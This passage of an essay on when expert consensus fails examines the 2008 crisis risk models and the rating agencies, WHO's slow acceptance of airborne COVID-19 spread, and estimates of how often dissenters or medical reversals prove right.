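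He concluded that the changes "may also create a greater (albeit still small) probability of a catastrophic meltdown", and that banks might not be able to supply cash to the markets if one occurred. He suggested that managers should have some of their own wealth at stake. In a footnote, he warned that ratings designed for corporate bonds could mislead investors in CDOs.

Donald Kohn, a governor of the Federal Reserve, gave the official reply to Rajan. Kohn (2005) defended what he called the Greenspan doctrine, the belief that private interest and new technology will generally make people better off in a stable economy. On this view, the new securities spread risk to those who could best bear it, and might help explain why growth and inflation had become steadier. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, called Rajan's premise misguided and, by most accounts, Luddite.

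Popular accounts portray Rajan as a lone prophet among scoffers. The Week's *How an Indian predicted at Jackson Hole a future danger the world* (2026) describes a general consensus to ignore the naysayer. But the host bank's summary, Kahn's *The Greenspan Era* (2005), reports that participants disagreed about whether markets had become riskier. The other speaker who commented on Rajan's paper was Hyun Song Shin, one of the seven who had written to the Basel Committee. Greenspan himself cautioned that history had "not dealt kindly" with the aftermath of long periods when investors asked little reward for risk, though he also expected the housing boom to "simmer down".

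Ben Chu, a columnist for *The Independent*, thinks Rajan's claim to have foreseen the crisis is unimpeachable (*Last laugh for the luddite*). That is fair for the motives and the danger to the banks, but Rajan was less accurate about where the danger lay. He thought banks sold the safer parts of what they created and kept the most volatile parts, typically the first losses. Several banks instead got into serious trouble by keeping or insuring huge amounts of the top slices because these looked almost riskless. Those slices paid a little extra every year and failed all at once, which fits his account of hidden risk better than his own example did.

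### What happened to the top-rated securities

House prices across the United States began to fall in 2006, and mortgage defaults rose. Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its triple-A rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Only six American companies had that rating in early 2010. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006.

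The CDOs did worse, and the commission found that more than 80% of their triple-A slices ended up with a junk rating, the grade for debts that may well not be repaid. Nate Silver reported in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that Standard & Poor's had put the chance of a triple-A CDO slice defaulting within five years at 0.12%. The agency's own later figures showed that about 28% defaulted, more than 200 times the forecast rate.

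A downgraded security did not necessarily lose money. Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig followed the original mortgage securities, the ones made directly from home loans, up to 2013. They found that those rated triple-A had lost 2.3% on average, and that the subprime ones among them had lost less. The worst errors were in the CDOs, where agencies had to judge how slices of different pools would fail together. MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *‘A device for being able to book P&L’*, cite estimates that CDOs made from such securities cost Citigroup $34 billion, the insurer AIG $33 billion, Merrill Lynch $26 billion and UBS $22 billion.

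### Whether the formula was to blame

Felix Salmon made Li notorious in February 2009 with *Recipe for Disaster*, an article in *Wired*. He wrote that Li's formula would "go down in history as instrumental in causing the unfathomable losses" (Salmon, 2009). He described the flaw as technical and said banks ignored warnings about it because they were making so much money.

MacKenzie and Spears show that the desks using descendants of Li's copula model were the derivatives departments of investment banks, which dealt mainly in corporate debt. These desks lost money in the crisis, sometimes a billion dollars, but destroying a global bank takes losses of $20 billion or more. The fatal losses came from mortgage CDOs, which the rating agencies evaluated largely with simpler models that predated Li's. Standard & Poor's did not adopt a full copula model until December 2005, and Fitch never did.

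MacKenzie and Spears put more weight on how the agencies divided their work. One group rated the mortgage securities using default records from the good years. Another group took those ratings as given and analysed the CDOs almost as if they contained corporate bonds, using correlations based largely on judgement. Neither group was responsible for assessing how a national fall in house prices would affect both stages.

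The Gaussian copula's lack of tail dependence was a real flaw, but perhaps not the decisive one. If a rating agency had switched to a t copula but kept the same default rates from the boom, it would still have given many undeserved triple-A ratings. It would have given far fewer if it had kept the Gaussian copula but assumed a high correlation for mortgage securities.

### Why people who knew better kept using it

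Some modellers criticised the Gaussian copula before the crisis began in summer 2007, although most stories about the crisis portray bankers who trusted a formula they did not understand. MacKenzie and Spears interviewed 29 modellers, eight of them before the crisis. Five of those eight gave an opinion on the copula, and four were critical, including two who had made important contributions to it. One said that it was not a model at all but "an elaborate interpolation". The fifth, a junior modeller at a hedge fund, was milder but admitted that it underestimated extreme events and was experimenting with a t copula.

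The modellers had noticed a symptom that anyone with the market data could see. If the model was right, one correlation figure should have explained the prices of every slice of the same pool. Instead, traders always had to use a higher figure for the top slice than for the middle ones, and on some days in May 2005, after Standard & Poor's downgraded General Motors and Ford, no figure worked. The modellers patched the model and kept using it.

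Part of the reason was how banks paid traders. Suppose a trader sells a ten-year contract for $100 that is worth $95. If the bank can book the $5 as profit on the first day, the trader's bonus rises that year. If it has to spread the profit over ten years, the trader will probably have left before most of it arrives. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, auditors insisted that first-day profits be calculated from observable inputs. They counted a correlation as observable if it was calculated from market prices with the standard model. A trader with a better but unfamiliar model would have found it harder to satisfy them.

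Risk managers also used the standard model to check that traders had hedged their positions, so a trader who relied on a different model would appear to be taking wild risks. Each month a data company sent the banks imaginary CDOs to price and told them how far their prices were from the average, and a price near the average satisfied the accountants. J.P. Morgan's modellers had invented the version that became standard, but the bank adopted it only about a year later, because everyone else had.

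One modeller told MacKenzie that someone who invented a far better model would seem to lose money on its hedges, perhaps for years, because everyone else would still set prices with the old model. The inventor would be proved right only after leaving the bank. The modeller thought a model's most important role was to be "a device for being able to book P&L" (profit and loss).

The banks already knew about the error, but they were stuck in the same way as Hanson's salmon. No bank could gain by correcting it alone.

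MacKenzie and Spears have a strong explanation of why banks kept a model that their own staff disliked. It applies less directly to the rating agencies, which had other reasons for keeping the model.

### The incentives of the rating agencies

The banks that created the securities paid the agencies to rate them, and could take their business elsewhere if they disliked the rating. In 2001 the seven specialists asked how regulators would prevent such "rating shopping". The inquiry commission later called the agencies essential to the crisis, and cited bad models, a lack of staff and pressure from the firms that paid them.

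The incentives of the agencies' customers may have mattered more. Many pension funds and insurers could buy only securities with high ratings, so a triple-A slice that paid slightly more than a triple-A bond would always sell. Anyone in the business could download the software Standard & Poor's used. Two of MacKenzie and Spears's interviewees had run programs that searched for the highest-paying pool of securities that would still get a large triple-A slice, and a third interviewee's firm sold software that did this. Securities usually pay more because investors think they are riskier.

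A small error in a model does little harm if people use the model passively, but here they sought out the securities whose risk it most understated. This helps explain why ratings that had worked tolerably well for corporate debt failed so badly for mortgages. The practice also removed a safeguard. Specialist investors used to study the underlying mortgages before buying the middle slices, but CDO managers who looked only at the rating outbid them. In 2009 MacKenzie asked a senior figure at one such firm which correlation model it had used and got a blank stare, as the firm had relied on the rating agencies.

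Incentives can't be the whole explanation, since banks also hurt themselves. Citigroup and Merrill Lynch would not have kept tens of billions of dollars of top slices if they had thought them dangerous. Goldman Sachs was a partial exception. It estimated default rates and correlations from current market prices instead of historical records, and MacKenzie and Spears suspect that this helped it get out of the subprime market late in 2006. Lawsuits prevented them from interviewing anyone there.

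### The forecasters on Bezemer's list

In June 2009 the economist Dirk Bezemer's paper *"No One Saw This Coming"* countered the common excuse that nobody had foreseen the crisis by listing 12 people who had. It included only people who had publicly predicted that a fall in property prices would cause a recession, explained their reasoning, and given some idea of when. Among them were Robert Shiller and Dean Baker, who thought American house prices were far too high; Wynne Godley, who studied the flows of money between households, companies and governments; and Steve Keen in Australia, who concentrated on private debt.

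Bezemer found that most of the 12 dissenters treated debt as something that has to be repaid out of income, and concluded that growth which depended on households borrowing more every year would have to stop. Most official forecasters' models left out this kind of household debt. If the experts' error was to think that house prices and borrowing could keep rising safely, most of the 12 were right for the right reason.

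The 12 forecasters did less well at explaining in advance why a fall in house prices would nearly bring down the banking system. That depended on the triple-A slices and the banks that held them, and few of the 12 made this their central argument. Taleb, Embrechts and Rajan were not on the list because none of them had forecast a recession caused by property. Some critics saw that house prices would fall and others saw that the banks' risk models would not detect the danger, but hardly anybody saw both.

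Several people on Bezemer's list were also right using reasoning that failed elsewhere. Nouriel Roubini had previously expected the trouble to come from America's foreign debts and a collapsing dollar. Peter Schiff also expected the dollar to collapse, and steered clients into foreign investments that lost heavily in 2008, when the dollar rose. Keen bet that Australian house prices would plunge too, and lost. Fred Harrison, a British writer, relied on a theory that land prices crash about every 18 years. Bezemer started from people who had been right and did not count those who had used similar reasoning to predict crises that never came.

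### Three tests for the risk models

The critics identified the experts' errors years before the 2008 crash, and the record is unusually good. It includes Taleb's reply in 1997, the Zürich paper in 1999, the letter to the Basel Committee in 2001 and Rajan's lecture in 2005. All of the critics made specific criticisms under their own names, and apart from Taleb they wrote almost nothing against anyone's character.

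The critics correctly described the general kind of error. VaR did hide extreme losses, banks did all sell together, and pay did reward hidden risks. But the most damaging mistake was the way rating agencies estimated how many mortgages, and how many slices of mortgage pools, would fail at once. None of the early critics could have named it exactly, because only 3% of CDOs were made from slices of mortgage pools in 1997 to 1999. Rajan came close in a 2005 footnote, in which he warned about ratings that did not suit the instrument.

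An outsider with a statistics textbook could have put a correlation of 0.1 and then 0.3 into the formula, seen the defaults in a bad year double, and asked the agencies how they knew which was right. The agencies had very little data from bad years. That would not have shown that the securities were going to fail, but it would have been enough to act on. Wegener and Marshall had to prove that something was true, whereas a triple-A rating is a claim to near certainty, and a critic only has to show that nobody has grounds for that certainty.

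Outsiders could also find out what the experts really thought. A policy of deferring to experts depends on knowing their views, and in finance the institutions' behaviour was a poor guide to these. MacKenzie, a sociologist with no position in banking, learned how little the modellers trusted the copula by asking them in 2006 and early 2007. He did not foresee the crisis, however. He and Spears recall an unease in those early interviews whose source neither side could identify. They later understood that this was because they had been questioning investment banks about their most sophisticated models, while the disaster was developing in the rating agencies' simpler ones.

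## Airborne spread of COVID-19, 2020 to 2024

On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) posted "FACT: COVID-19 is NOT airborne" on social media and called claims to the contrary misinformation. Scientists who study how particles move through air were already objecting. Thirteen months later WHO accepted that people catch the disease by inhaling small particles, and in 2024 it dropped the definitions on which it had based its first advice.

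Respiratory infections spread in three main ways: through droplets that land in someone's eyes, nose or mouth, through germs on hands and surfaces, and through aerosols, particles small enough to float and be inhaled. In *Modes of transmission of virus causing COVID-19*, a scientific brief of 29 March 2020, WHO wrote that the virus spread mainly "through respiratory droplets and contact routes". It defined droplets as particles wider than 5 to 10 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) and said that they infect people within a metre. It agreed that particles smaller than 5 micrometres can float for a long time, but thought they might spread COVID-19 only during procedures such as putting a breathing tube into a patient. WHO therefore stressed handwashing and distance, and advised hospital staff to wear respirators (tight-fitting masks that filter out fine particles) only for those procedures.

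### How long a droplet stays up

A small sphere falling through still air soon reaches a steady speed, at which drag balances its weight. Stokes' law gives that speed:

speed = d² × g × ρ ÷ (18 × η)

Here d is the droplet's width in metres, g is gravitational acceleration (9.81), ρ is the droplet's density (about 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre, like water) and η is the viscosity of air (about 0.000018). A droplet 5 micrometres wide falls at 0.000005² × 9.81 × 1,000 ÷ (18 × 0.000018), or about 0.00076 metres a second. It takes 33 minutes to fall 1.5 metres, roughly the distance from mouth to floor. A droplet 100 micrometres wide is 20 times as wide, so it falls 20² = 400 times as fast and lands in 5 seconds. *Airborne transmission of respiratory viruses* (Wang, Prather and colleagues, 2021) gives the same two times.

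Indoor air is always moving a little, so the last column shows how far a slow draught of 3 centimetres a second would carry each droplet before it landed.

| Width of droplet | Time to fall 1.5 m | Distance in a slow draught |
|---|---|---|
| 5 micrometres | 33 minutes | 60 m |
| 10 micrometres | 8 minutes | 15 m |
| 20 micrometres | 2 minutes | 4 m |
| 50 micrometres | 20 seconds | 60 cm |
| 100 micrometres | 5 seconds | 15 cm |

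Real droplets stay up longer than this because people breathe out a warm, moist cloud that carries droplets of all sizes, and because the droplets dry out on the way. Unless the air is very humid, they shrink within seconds to between 20 and 40% of their original width, so a droplet that starts at 50 micrometres can end up at 10 to 20 and float for minutes.

WHO's boundary between particles that fall nearby and particles that float was therefore too low by a factor of 10 to 20. This doesn't prove that COVID-19 spreads through the air, because floating particles must also carry enough live virus to infect someone. Wang and colleagues cite measurements that contradict the assumption that virus is evenly mixed through saliva. If it were, a 100-micrometre droplet would carry 8,000 times as much virus as a 5-micrometre one, in proportion to its volume. But in samples from influenza patients, more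 than half of the virus's genetic material was in particles smaller than about 5 micrometres.

### The appeal of July 2020

Some early public health announcements in China described the virus as airborne. In March 2020 a researcher writing in the medical journal *JAMA* questioned the division of exhaled particles into droplets and aerosols, because an exhaled cloud can carry droplets of every size for many metres.

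The best-known challenge came on 6 July 2020, when Lidia Morawska, who studies air quality in Brisbane, and Donald Milton, who studies environmental health at the University of Maryland, appealed to doctors and health authorities to recognise the risk of airborne spread. Their paper, *It Is Time to Address Airborne Transmission of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)* (2020), had the support of 239 scientists from 32 countries. The supporters' fields included virology, aerosol physics, epidemiology, medicine and building engineering, according to *We ignore COVID-19 airborne spread indoors at our peril* (2020), a press release from Morawska's university, QUT.

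The appeal's firmest claim was that people exhale viruses in particles small enough to float. Morawska and Milton wrote that studies had shown this "beyond any reasonable doubt". Much of this evidence came from other viruses, such as influenza. For COVID-19, they relied mainly on outbreaks. In a restaurant in China, the virus had spread among people at three tables, and video recordings showed no direct or indirect contact between the parties.

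They also cited a study of a choir rehearsal in Skagit Valley, in the United States, where one singer with symptoms apparently infected 53 of the 61 people present. The singers had little face-to-face contact and were careful about their hands. The researchers who studied the outbreak used the Wells–Riley formula for the chance that a person in a shared room catches an airborne disease:

chance of infection = 1 − e^(−I·q·p·t/Q)

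The expected share of people infected is 1 − e^(−Iqpt/Q), where I is the number of infectious people, q the rate at which each gives off infectious doses, p the rate at which each of the others breathes, t the time they spend together and Q the rate at which fresh air enters. In the choir, 87% caught the disease, so Iqpt/Q must have been about 2.03. Twice as much fresh air would have halved that number and cut the share infected to 64%, and four times as much would have cut the share to 40%. If heavy droplets or dirty hands had infected the singers, more fresh air would have made almost no difference.

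Comparing well and badly ventilated rooms, or indoor and outdoor spread, could therefore help distinguish the two theories. Outbreaks happened overwhelmingly indoors, often in badly ventilated rooms. Wang and colleagues argue that only airborne spread can explain this, since heavy droplets fall the same way outdoors. That is slightly too strong, because people outdoors may also stand farther apart and talk for less time, but these differences alone seem unlikely to explain so large a gap.

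Morawska and Milton called the evidence for airborne spread "admittedly incomplete", but added that it was just as incomplete for large droplets and surfaces. This was a fair criticism of WHO, which demanded proof of airborne spread but assumed the other routes. They wanted the authorities to guard against every route that might matter by ventilating and filtering the air and avoiding crowds. They did not explain how the boundary of 5 micrometres had got into the guidance.

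### Where the five micrometres came from

In *How did we get here*, Randall, Ewing and colleagues (2021) traced the source of the 5-micrometre boundary between droplets and aerosols in official guidance. Many guidelines cited no source. The citations in those that did often led back to William Wells, a Harvard engineer who in 1934 worked out which droplets reach the ground before they dry. But Wells had put the boundary at 100 micrometres.

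The 5-micrometre figure came from research on a different question. In the 1930s and 1940s, specialists in industrial health studied which particles damage workers' lungs and found that only those of about 1 to 5 micrometres reach the deepest part. Alexander Langmuir, the chief epidemiologist at the agency that became the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), repeated the finding in a 1951 lecture on germ warfare. In 1964 he used 5 micrometres to separate large droplets from aerosols, and explained that size matters because it affects where particles land in the lungs.

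Tuberculosis probably helped establish the 5-micrometre limit. In 1962 Wells's colleagues published an experiment in which they piped air from a tuberculosis ward to 150 guinea pigs for two years. About three animals a month caught the disease, while none did in a second group whose air had passed under ultraviolet light. Tuberculosis became the first important natural disease that modern medicine accepted as airborne. The bacterium has to reach the deep lung to infect, so 5 micrometres was a relevant limit for tuberculosis. Later guidance treated the same number as the size at which particles stop floating, and applied it to every respiratory disease. The coronavirus can start an infection in the nose, so larger particles matter too.

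Both original findings were sound. The error seems to have come from using the number from one to answer the question the other had addressed. Randall and colleagues found no document in which anyone makes this switch. They infer it from the pattern of citations and say only that it "appears to be" the source. There is no doubt that the number was wrong.

*What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* (Jimenez, Marr and colleagues, 2022) begins its account with Charles Chapin, the health officer of Providence, Rhode Island, who argued in 1910 that most infections pass by contact or at close range. Doctors had once blamed bad air for cholera, malaria and childbed fever, and Chapin wanted to free people from "the specter of infected air". He feared that nobody would bother to avoid contact if they thought the air was full of germs.

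Chapin knew of experiments that pointed the other way. In 1905 the microbiologist M. H. Gordon gargled with a broth of harmless bacteria and recited Shakespeare to an empty House of Commons, and colonies grew on plates more than 21 metres away. But Chapin reasoned that diseases that spread most easily at close range must spread by heavy droplets. This does not follow, because floating particles are also most concentrated near the mouth, like cigarette smoke. Langmuir made the same mistake. When illness fell in army barracks after crowding was reduced, he and his colleagues took it as support for droplets, though it would also have fallen if the men had been inhaling the germs. In a model that Wang and colleagues describe, heavy droplets dominate only within 20 centimetres of a person talking or 50 centimetres of a person coughing.

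Chapin's inference that a disease of close contact must spread by droplets probably did more harm than the wrong number. WHO could have corrected the boundary from 5 to 100 micrometres and still reached the same conclusion. Without the inference, it would have had to ask whether the small particles that make up most of what people exhale could infect someone nearby, even if it had kept the 5-micrometre boundary.

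### What was in print, and when

The official position changed in stages, and critics published parts of their explanation before, during and after them.

| Date | Critics | WHO |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | *JAMA* article questions the droplet–aerosol division | States that COVID-19 is not airborne |
| July 2020 | Morawska and Milton publish the appeal | Concedes that airborne spread is possible, but thinks it unlikely |
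| November 2020 | | Promotes ventilation |
| April 2021 | | Accepts that inhaling aerosols is an important route |
| August 2021 | Wang and colleagues support a boundary of 100 micrometres | |
| October 2021 | Randall and colleagues trace the 5 micrometres | |
| December 2021 | | Calls the virus airborne on one web page |
| August 2022 | Jimenez and colleagues trace the reasons for the resistance | |
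| April 2024 | | Drops all size boundaries |

WHO took its first step three days after the appeal, when *Transmission of SARS-CoV-2* (2020) said that airborne spread "cannot be ruled out". In a *BMJ* editorial, Wilson, Corbett and Tovey called this response reserved and arguably mistaken. WHO also repeated the boundary of 5 micrometres. It began to promote ventilation in November without explaining why, although ventilation does nothing about droplets that fall to the floor. WHO avoided the word "airborne" in its statement of April 2021. At about that time, a senior WHO official told an interviewer that the agency recommended ventilation because the virus "can be airborne", but avoided using the word.

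The CDC was not straightforward either. In September 2020 it posted a statement on its website accepting airborne spread, then took it down three days later. It acknowledged the importance of inhalation on 7 May 2021.

Many researchers had accepted airborne spread sooner. In October 2020, *A mathematical framework for estimating risk of airborne transmission of COVID-19* described an "emerging consensus" that inhalation matters. In March 2021, *The ventilation of buildings and other mitigating measures for COVID-19* called the usual size boundary "somewhat arbitrary". About two weeks before WHO's April statement, Bazant and Bush (2021) wrote in *A guideline to limit indoor airborne transmission of COVID-19* that scientists now thought airborne spread was the main route.

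Before WHO accepted that COVID-19 spreads by inhalation, critics had published the outbreak evidence, their objection to dividing respiratory particles into two kinds, and a correct size boundary that had been in print since 1934. A journal published the history of the mistake only after WHO accepted inhalation, but more than two years before WHO dropped its 5-micron cutoff.

WHO's *Global technical consultation report on proposed terminology for pathogens* (2024) came out of a consultation that began in November 2021 and involved 41 experts, including Morawska and Milton. The experts agreed that "infectious respiratory particles" come in a continuous range of sizes with no cut-off. They also agreed to use "airborne transmission" for inhaling these particles at any distance, and "direct deposition" for particles landing on someone's eyes, nose or mouth.

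The dissenters won the argument about physics, but the members did not agree on which precautions hospitals should take. If people can inhale a virus at close range, a cautious hospital might have to give respirators to everyone at risk, and some members worried about the cost, especially in poor countries. WHO wrote that there was "NO suggestion" that full airborne precautions should apply in all settings and to all diseases.

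### The officials' reasons

WHO attributed much of the trouble to different professions using "airborne" in different ways. This is partly right. To hospital staff the word meant isolation rooms and respirators, and to the public it suggested something worse. Harvard Chan School's *Scientists warn about airborne coronavirus infection* reports epidemiologist William Hanage's remark that some people might imagine droplets drifting down streets and through letter boxes, when the virus seemed most infectious in prolonged close contact indoors. But vocabulary doesn't explain the early advice. If WHO had believed people were inhaling the virus in shared rooms, it could have told them to open the windows in March 2020, whatever it called the process.

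The evidence was also thin at the time. In its March brief, WHO noted that an analysis of 75,465 Chinese cases had reported no airborne spread, and that researchers had found no trace of the virus in the air of some patients' rooms. The virus had stayed infectious in aerosols for three hours in a laboratory, but those aerosols came from a powerful machine that did not reproduce the conditions of a cough. Where researchers did find the virus's genetic material in air, it might have come from dead virus.

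These were good reasons to doubt that airborne spread had been proved, but weak reasons to think it was false. Knowing that one patient sat near another doesn't show whether the second inhaled the virus or caught a droplet in the eye. Investigators would probably have reported no airborne spread whether or not it occurred, so their finding from 75,465 cases was almost no evidence against it. Negative air tests are only slightly better evidence, because sampling machines often destroy viruses. Laboratories with gentler equipment later recovered live coronavirus from air. Jimenez and colleagues write that nobody has done this for measles, which everyone accepts is airborne, but Wang and colleagues list measles among the viruses that researchers have cultured from air.

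Experts also compared COVID-19 with measles, which one person passes to 12 to 18 others on average in a population without immunity. Early estimates for COVID-19 were much lower, so it did not look like an airborne disease. But a low average does not rule out airborne spread. Tuberculosis spreads only through the air, and one person with it infects 0.26 to 4.3 others on average. The average for COVID-19 also obscured how unevenly it spread, with 10 to 20% of infected people causing 80 to 90% of further infections. For some seventy years, doctors had resisted the idea that measles itself was airborne.

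Masks were the most practical concern. Respirators were scarce in early 2020, and hospitals could not build isolation rooms quickly. Jimenez and colleagues think that health agencies feared the financial and legal consequences of the word "airborne", and later feared embarrassment. They quote an unnamed government adviser who wanted an approach that would "allow [us] to save face". Their account warrants the same caution as the memoirs of other vindicated dissenters, because they wrote it in 2022, after their view had prevailed, and several of them had helped to draft the appeal. Scarcity is a reason to ration respirators, not to deny that a virus is airborne. In March 2020 the CDC recommended airborne precautions for all care of COVID-19 patients and accepted ordinary medical masks where respirators ran short.

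Advice to keep a distance was still useful because distance reduces exposure to both droplets and aerosols, which made the wrong explanation harder to notice. The explanation caused harm when people used it to choose other measures. Jimenez and colleagues say that schools spent billions of dollars on plastic screens, which can obstruct ventilation and may have increased infections. In March 2020, WHO could reasonably have said that it did not know whether the virus was airborne, but it had no good grounds for calling claims of airborne spread misinformation.

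### What an outsider could have calculated

The result on the first of the three tests is mixed. Critics named the general error, the division into droplets that fall and aerosols that float, more than a year before WHO accepted inhalation. The detailed account of where the size cutoff came from appeared later. On the second test, the cutoff was certainly wrong, but Chapin's inference from close-range spread was at least as important, and the July 2020 appeal did not single it out.

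The wrong number was the easiest error in these cases for an outsider to check. Calculating a droplet's fall takes one line of arithmetic, and anyone unsure of it could have asked a physicist who studied air pollution or rain and had no stake in hospital policy. The sources were just as easy to check. WHO cited only its own 2014 guidance for its definition of a droplet, and Jimenez and colleagues found the correct boundary on a web page of the CDC's occupational medicine branch.

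WHO's committee on infection control included several experts on handwashing and none on airborne disease, according to Randall and colleagues. Someone who wanted to defer to the experts in 2020 had to decide which ones. The aerosol scientists who signed the appeal were the experts on how far a 10-micrometre droplet travels.

In the spring of 2020, a layman could have found out that WHO had no basis for its certainty that COVID-19 was not airborne, even without being able to settle how much of the disease spread by air. That was reason enough to take easy precautions, such as opening windows and moving gatherings outdoors, while researchers worked out the rest.

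## How often dissenters turn out right

Gregory Lewis argued that deferring to experts is the better policy because mavericks are wrong more often than they are right. That claim can't be tested on Semmelweis, Wegener and Marshall, because people remember them for being right. Plenty of other doctors must have had theories of childbed fever that came to nothing, and hardly anyone writes books about them. This selection effect distorts any collection of famous dissenters.

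Suppose two fields have each produced ten vindicated dissenters, but 20 people dissented in the first field and 10,000 in the second. Half the dissenters were right in the first field, and one in a thousand in the second. A historian looking for vindicated dissenters will find ten in each field and could describe both in much the same way.

The latest such book is *I Told You So!*, which Matt Kaplan, a science correspondent for *The Economist*, published in February 2026. His summary of the book, *The Greatest “I Told You So” Moments in History*, compares Semmelweis with Katalin Karikó, whose work on messenger RNA led to COVID-19 vaccines. Kirkus Reviews (2025) notes that the University of Pennsylvania demoted her when she could not win grants, and that she went on to share a Nobel Prize in 2023. By Kaplan's account, her critics doubted that messenger RNA had a future because it fell apart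 in the body, and they were right that it did, until she and the immunologist Drew Weissman found a way to prevent that. Two other heroes of the book, the French vets Henry Toussaint and Pierre Galtier, hardly count as dissenters. Kaplan says that Louis Pasteur copied their work on vaccines and then discredited them, which would be theft rather than resistance to a new idea.

*A book by Matt Kaplan tells the stories of the scientists*, a favourable review in New Humanist, says the lesson is not that all outsiders are correct. But the book cannot show what share of them are.

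The selection effect probably also hides some people who were right, because dissent that nobody makes public leaves no record, whether or not it is correct. During the pandemic, scientists told Kaplan about ideas he thought worth reporting and then asked him not to print them. Some feared ridicule, and one PhD student feared contradicting a supervisor.

### Ten names from a popular list

Famous cases also give a misleading picture of typical vindication. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander checked the first ten entries on a popular list of scientists whose colleagues had supposedly ridiculed them before accepting their ideas. He concluded in *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus*, a 2017 post on his blog Slate Star Codex, that only about a third fitted that description.

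Two cases fitted it well. Astronomers ignored Hannes Alfvén's ideas about the role of electrically charged gas in space for thirty years. Geologists scorned J Harlen Bretz for decades for saying a gigantic flood had carved the landscape of eastern Washington. Alexander gave half a point each to two more cases. Arthur Eddington attacked Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar's work on black holes in 1935, but Niels Bohr and Wolfgang Pauli quietly supported Chandrasekhar, who became a Fellow of the Royal Society in 1944. Scientists scorned Ernst Chladni's theory of meteorites for a few years but thought well of it after ten.

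The other cases did not fit. Svante Arrhenius's examiners were unimpressed by his thesis on charged atoms, but the leading chemist Wilhelm Ostwald travelled to Uppsala to recruit him. Robert Bakker, who argued that dinosaurs were warm-blooded, had learned the idea from his professor. Nobody ridiculed Francis Crick and James Watson. Their superiors did tell them to stop working on DNA, but because of academic politics.

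Alexander relied largely on short online biographies, and Bill Beatty, who compiled the list, published a reply. Ten names are a small sample, though Alexander took them in alphabetical order rather than picking ones that suited his case. All ten scientists were right, so the sample can't be used to estimate how often dissenters are right. It does suggest that dissenters who are right usually meet mild and short resistance. Alexander guessed that recognition took ten years on average and very rarely as long as thirty. Handwashing took more than thirty years to be accepted and continental drift more than fifty, so both are unusual even among dissenting ideas that proved right.

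If most correct dissenters persuade their field within a decade or so, those who have argued their case for thirty years without progress are less likely to be right than they were at the start. They may still be right, as Wegener's followers were about continental drift in 1945, when most geologists still rejected it.

### Two different rates

People who cite old scientific errors in support of a present-day dissenter tend to confuse how often the expert consensus is wrong with how often a given dissenter is right. The second figure can be much lower, because a wrong consensus can have many alternatives, and most of them will also be wrong. Doctors were wrong about the cause of ulcers for decades, but so was Edward Rosenow, who blamed streptococci from infected teeth.

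Suppose a field has 100 settled questions and is wrong about four of them. Each question attracts five dissenters, who all propose different answers. At most four of the 500 dissenters can be right, or 0.8%, although the consensus is wrong 4% of the time. If the dissenters say only that the experts are mistaken, all five on each of the four questions are right, which is 20 out of 500, or 4%.

The count also depends on whether it covers people or positions. The 239 scientists who supported the appeal about airborne COVID-19 could count as 239 vindicated dissenters or as one vindicated position.

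Alexander roughly estimated the first rate in an earlier post, *How Common Are Science Failures?*, which he wrote to judge how likely climate scientists were to be wrong. He counted only errors since 1900 that concerned a central theory of a whole field. The correct view also had to be well known, and a large group, mostly outside the scientific establishment, had to be arguing for it while scientists refused to listen. He could think of three: the Soviet Union's rejection of genetics under Trofim Lysenko, Freudian psychoanalysis, and behaviourism, the school of psychology that refused to study thoughts and feelings. He guessed that about 50 fields had each had about five central theories since 1900, which made 3 failures in 250, or 1.2%. He raised this to 3.6% to allow for undetected failures.

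The denominator is a guess, and with one central theory per field instead of five the rate would be 6%. Alexander listed the failures from memory, and a reader pointed out that two of the three came from subjects he knew particularly well. He agreed that this was an excellent point, since he may have missed failures in fields he knew less about. His conditions are also very strict. None of the vindicated dissents from handwashing to COVID-19 would clearly qualify, because they were too early or the dissenters were mostly specialists and not a large group of outsiders. So the estimate is best read as the rate at which amateurs beat a united profession on a central question.

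Dellsén argues in *Consensus versus Unanimity* that a few dissenting experts can be a reason to trust the majority more. Scientists sometimes follow one another into error. In the early twentieth century, several French physicists reported seeing "N-rays", a nonexistent kind of radiation, after the eminent René Blondlot announced that he had discovered them. If nearly everyone in a field adopts the majority view without looking at the evidence, the result will be unanimity. A field with a few holdouts is less likely to have formed its opinion this way, so its majority view is better evidence for an outsider. Dellsén restricts the argument to questions on which experts could plausibly be mistaken. The argument also assumes that the holdouts are sincere, which was not always true of the scientists who defended tobacco.

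### Medical practices that failed their trials

Medicine has better figures on how often the experts are wrong, because doctors run trials of treatments they already use. When a trial finds that an established practice is no better than a lesser one, such as a placebo or an older treatment, researchers call the result a medical reversal. Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013), in *A decade of reversal*, reviewed every original article that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010 and found 363 that tested an established practice. Of these, 146 reversed the practice, 138 confirmed it and the rest were inconclusive.

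Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, extended the search to *JAMA*, *The Lancet* and later years of the *New England Journal*. They counted only randomised trials and dropped 19 apparent reversals that a systematic review contradicted. They found 396 reversals in 3,017 trials, or 13%. Those reversals make up 24% of the 1,644 trials that remain after excluding the 1,373 that tested new practices. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* covers leading cancer journals from 2009 to 2018 and reports a lower rate.

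| Review | Tests of established practices | Reversals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues, one journal | 363 | 146 | 40% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues, three journals | 1,644 | 396 | 24% |
| Cancer journals | 495 | 64 | 13% |

The 13% to 40% range doesn't measure how much of medicine is useless, because researchers rarely pay for a trial of something nobody doubts, and leading journals choose which trials to print. Prasad and colleagues' other figures show how strong this selection can be. Of 981 articles on new practices, 756 (77%) found that the new practice beat the standard one. The success rate for all new medical ideas is surely lower, because the bad ones mostly fail before they reach a leading journal.

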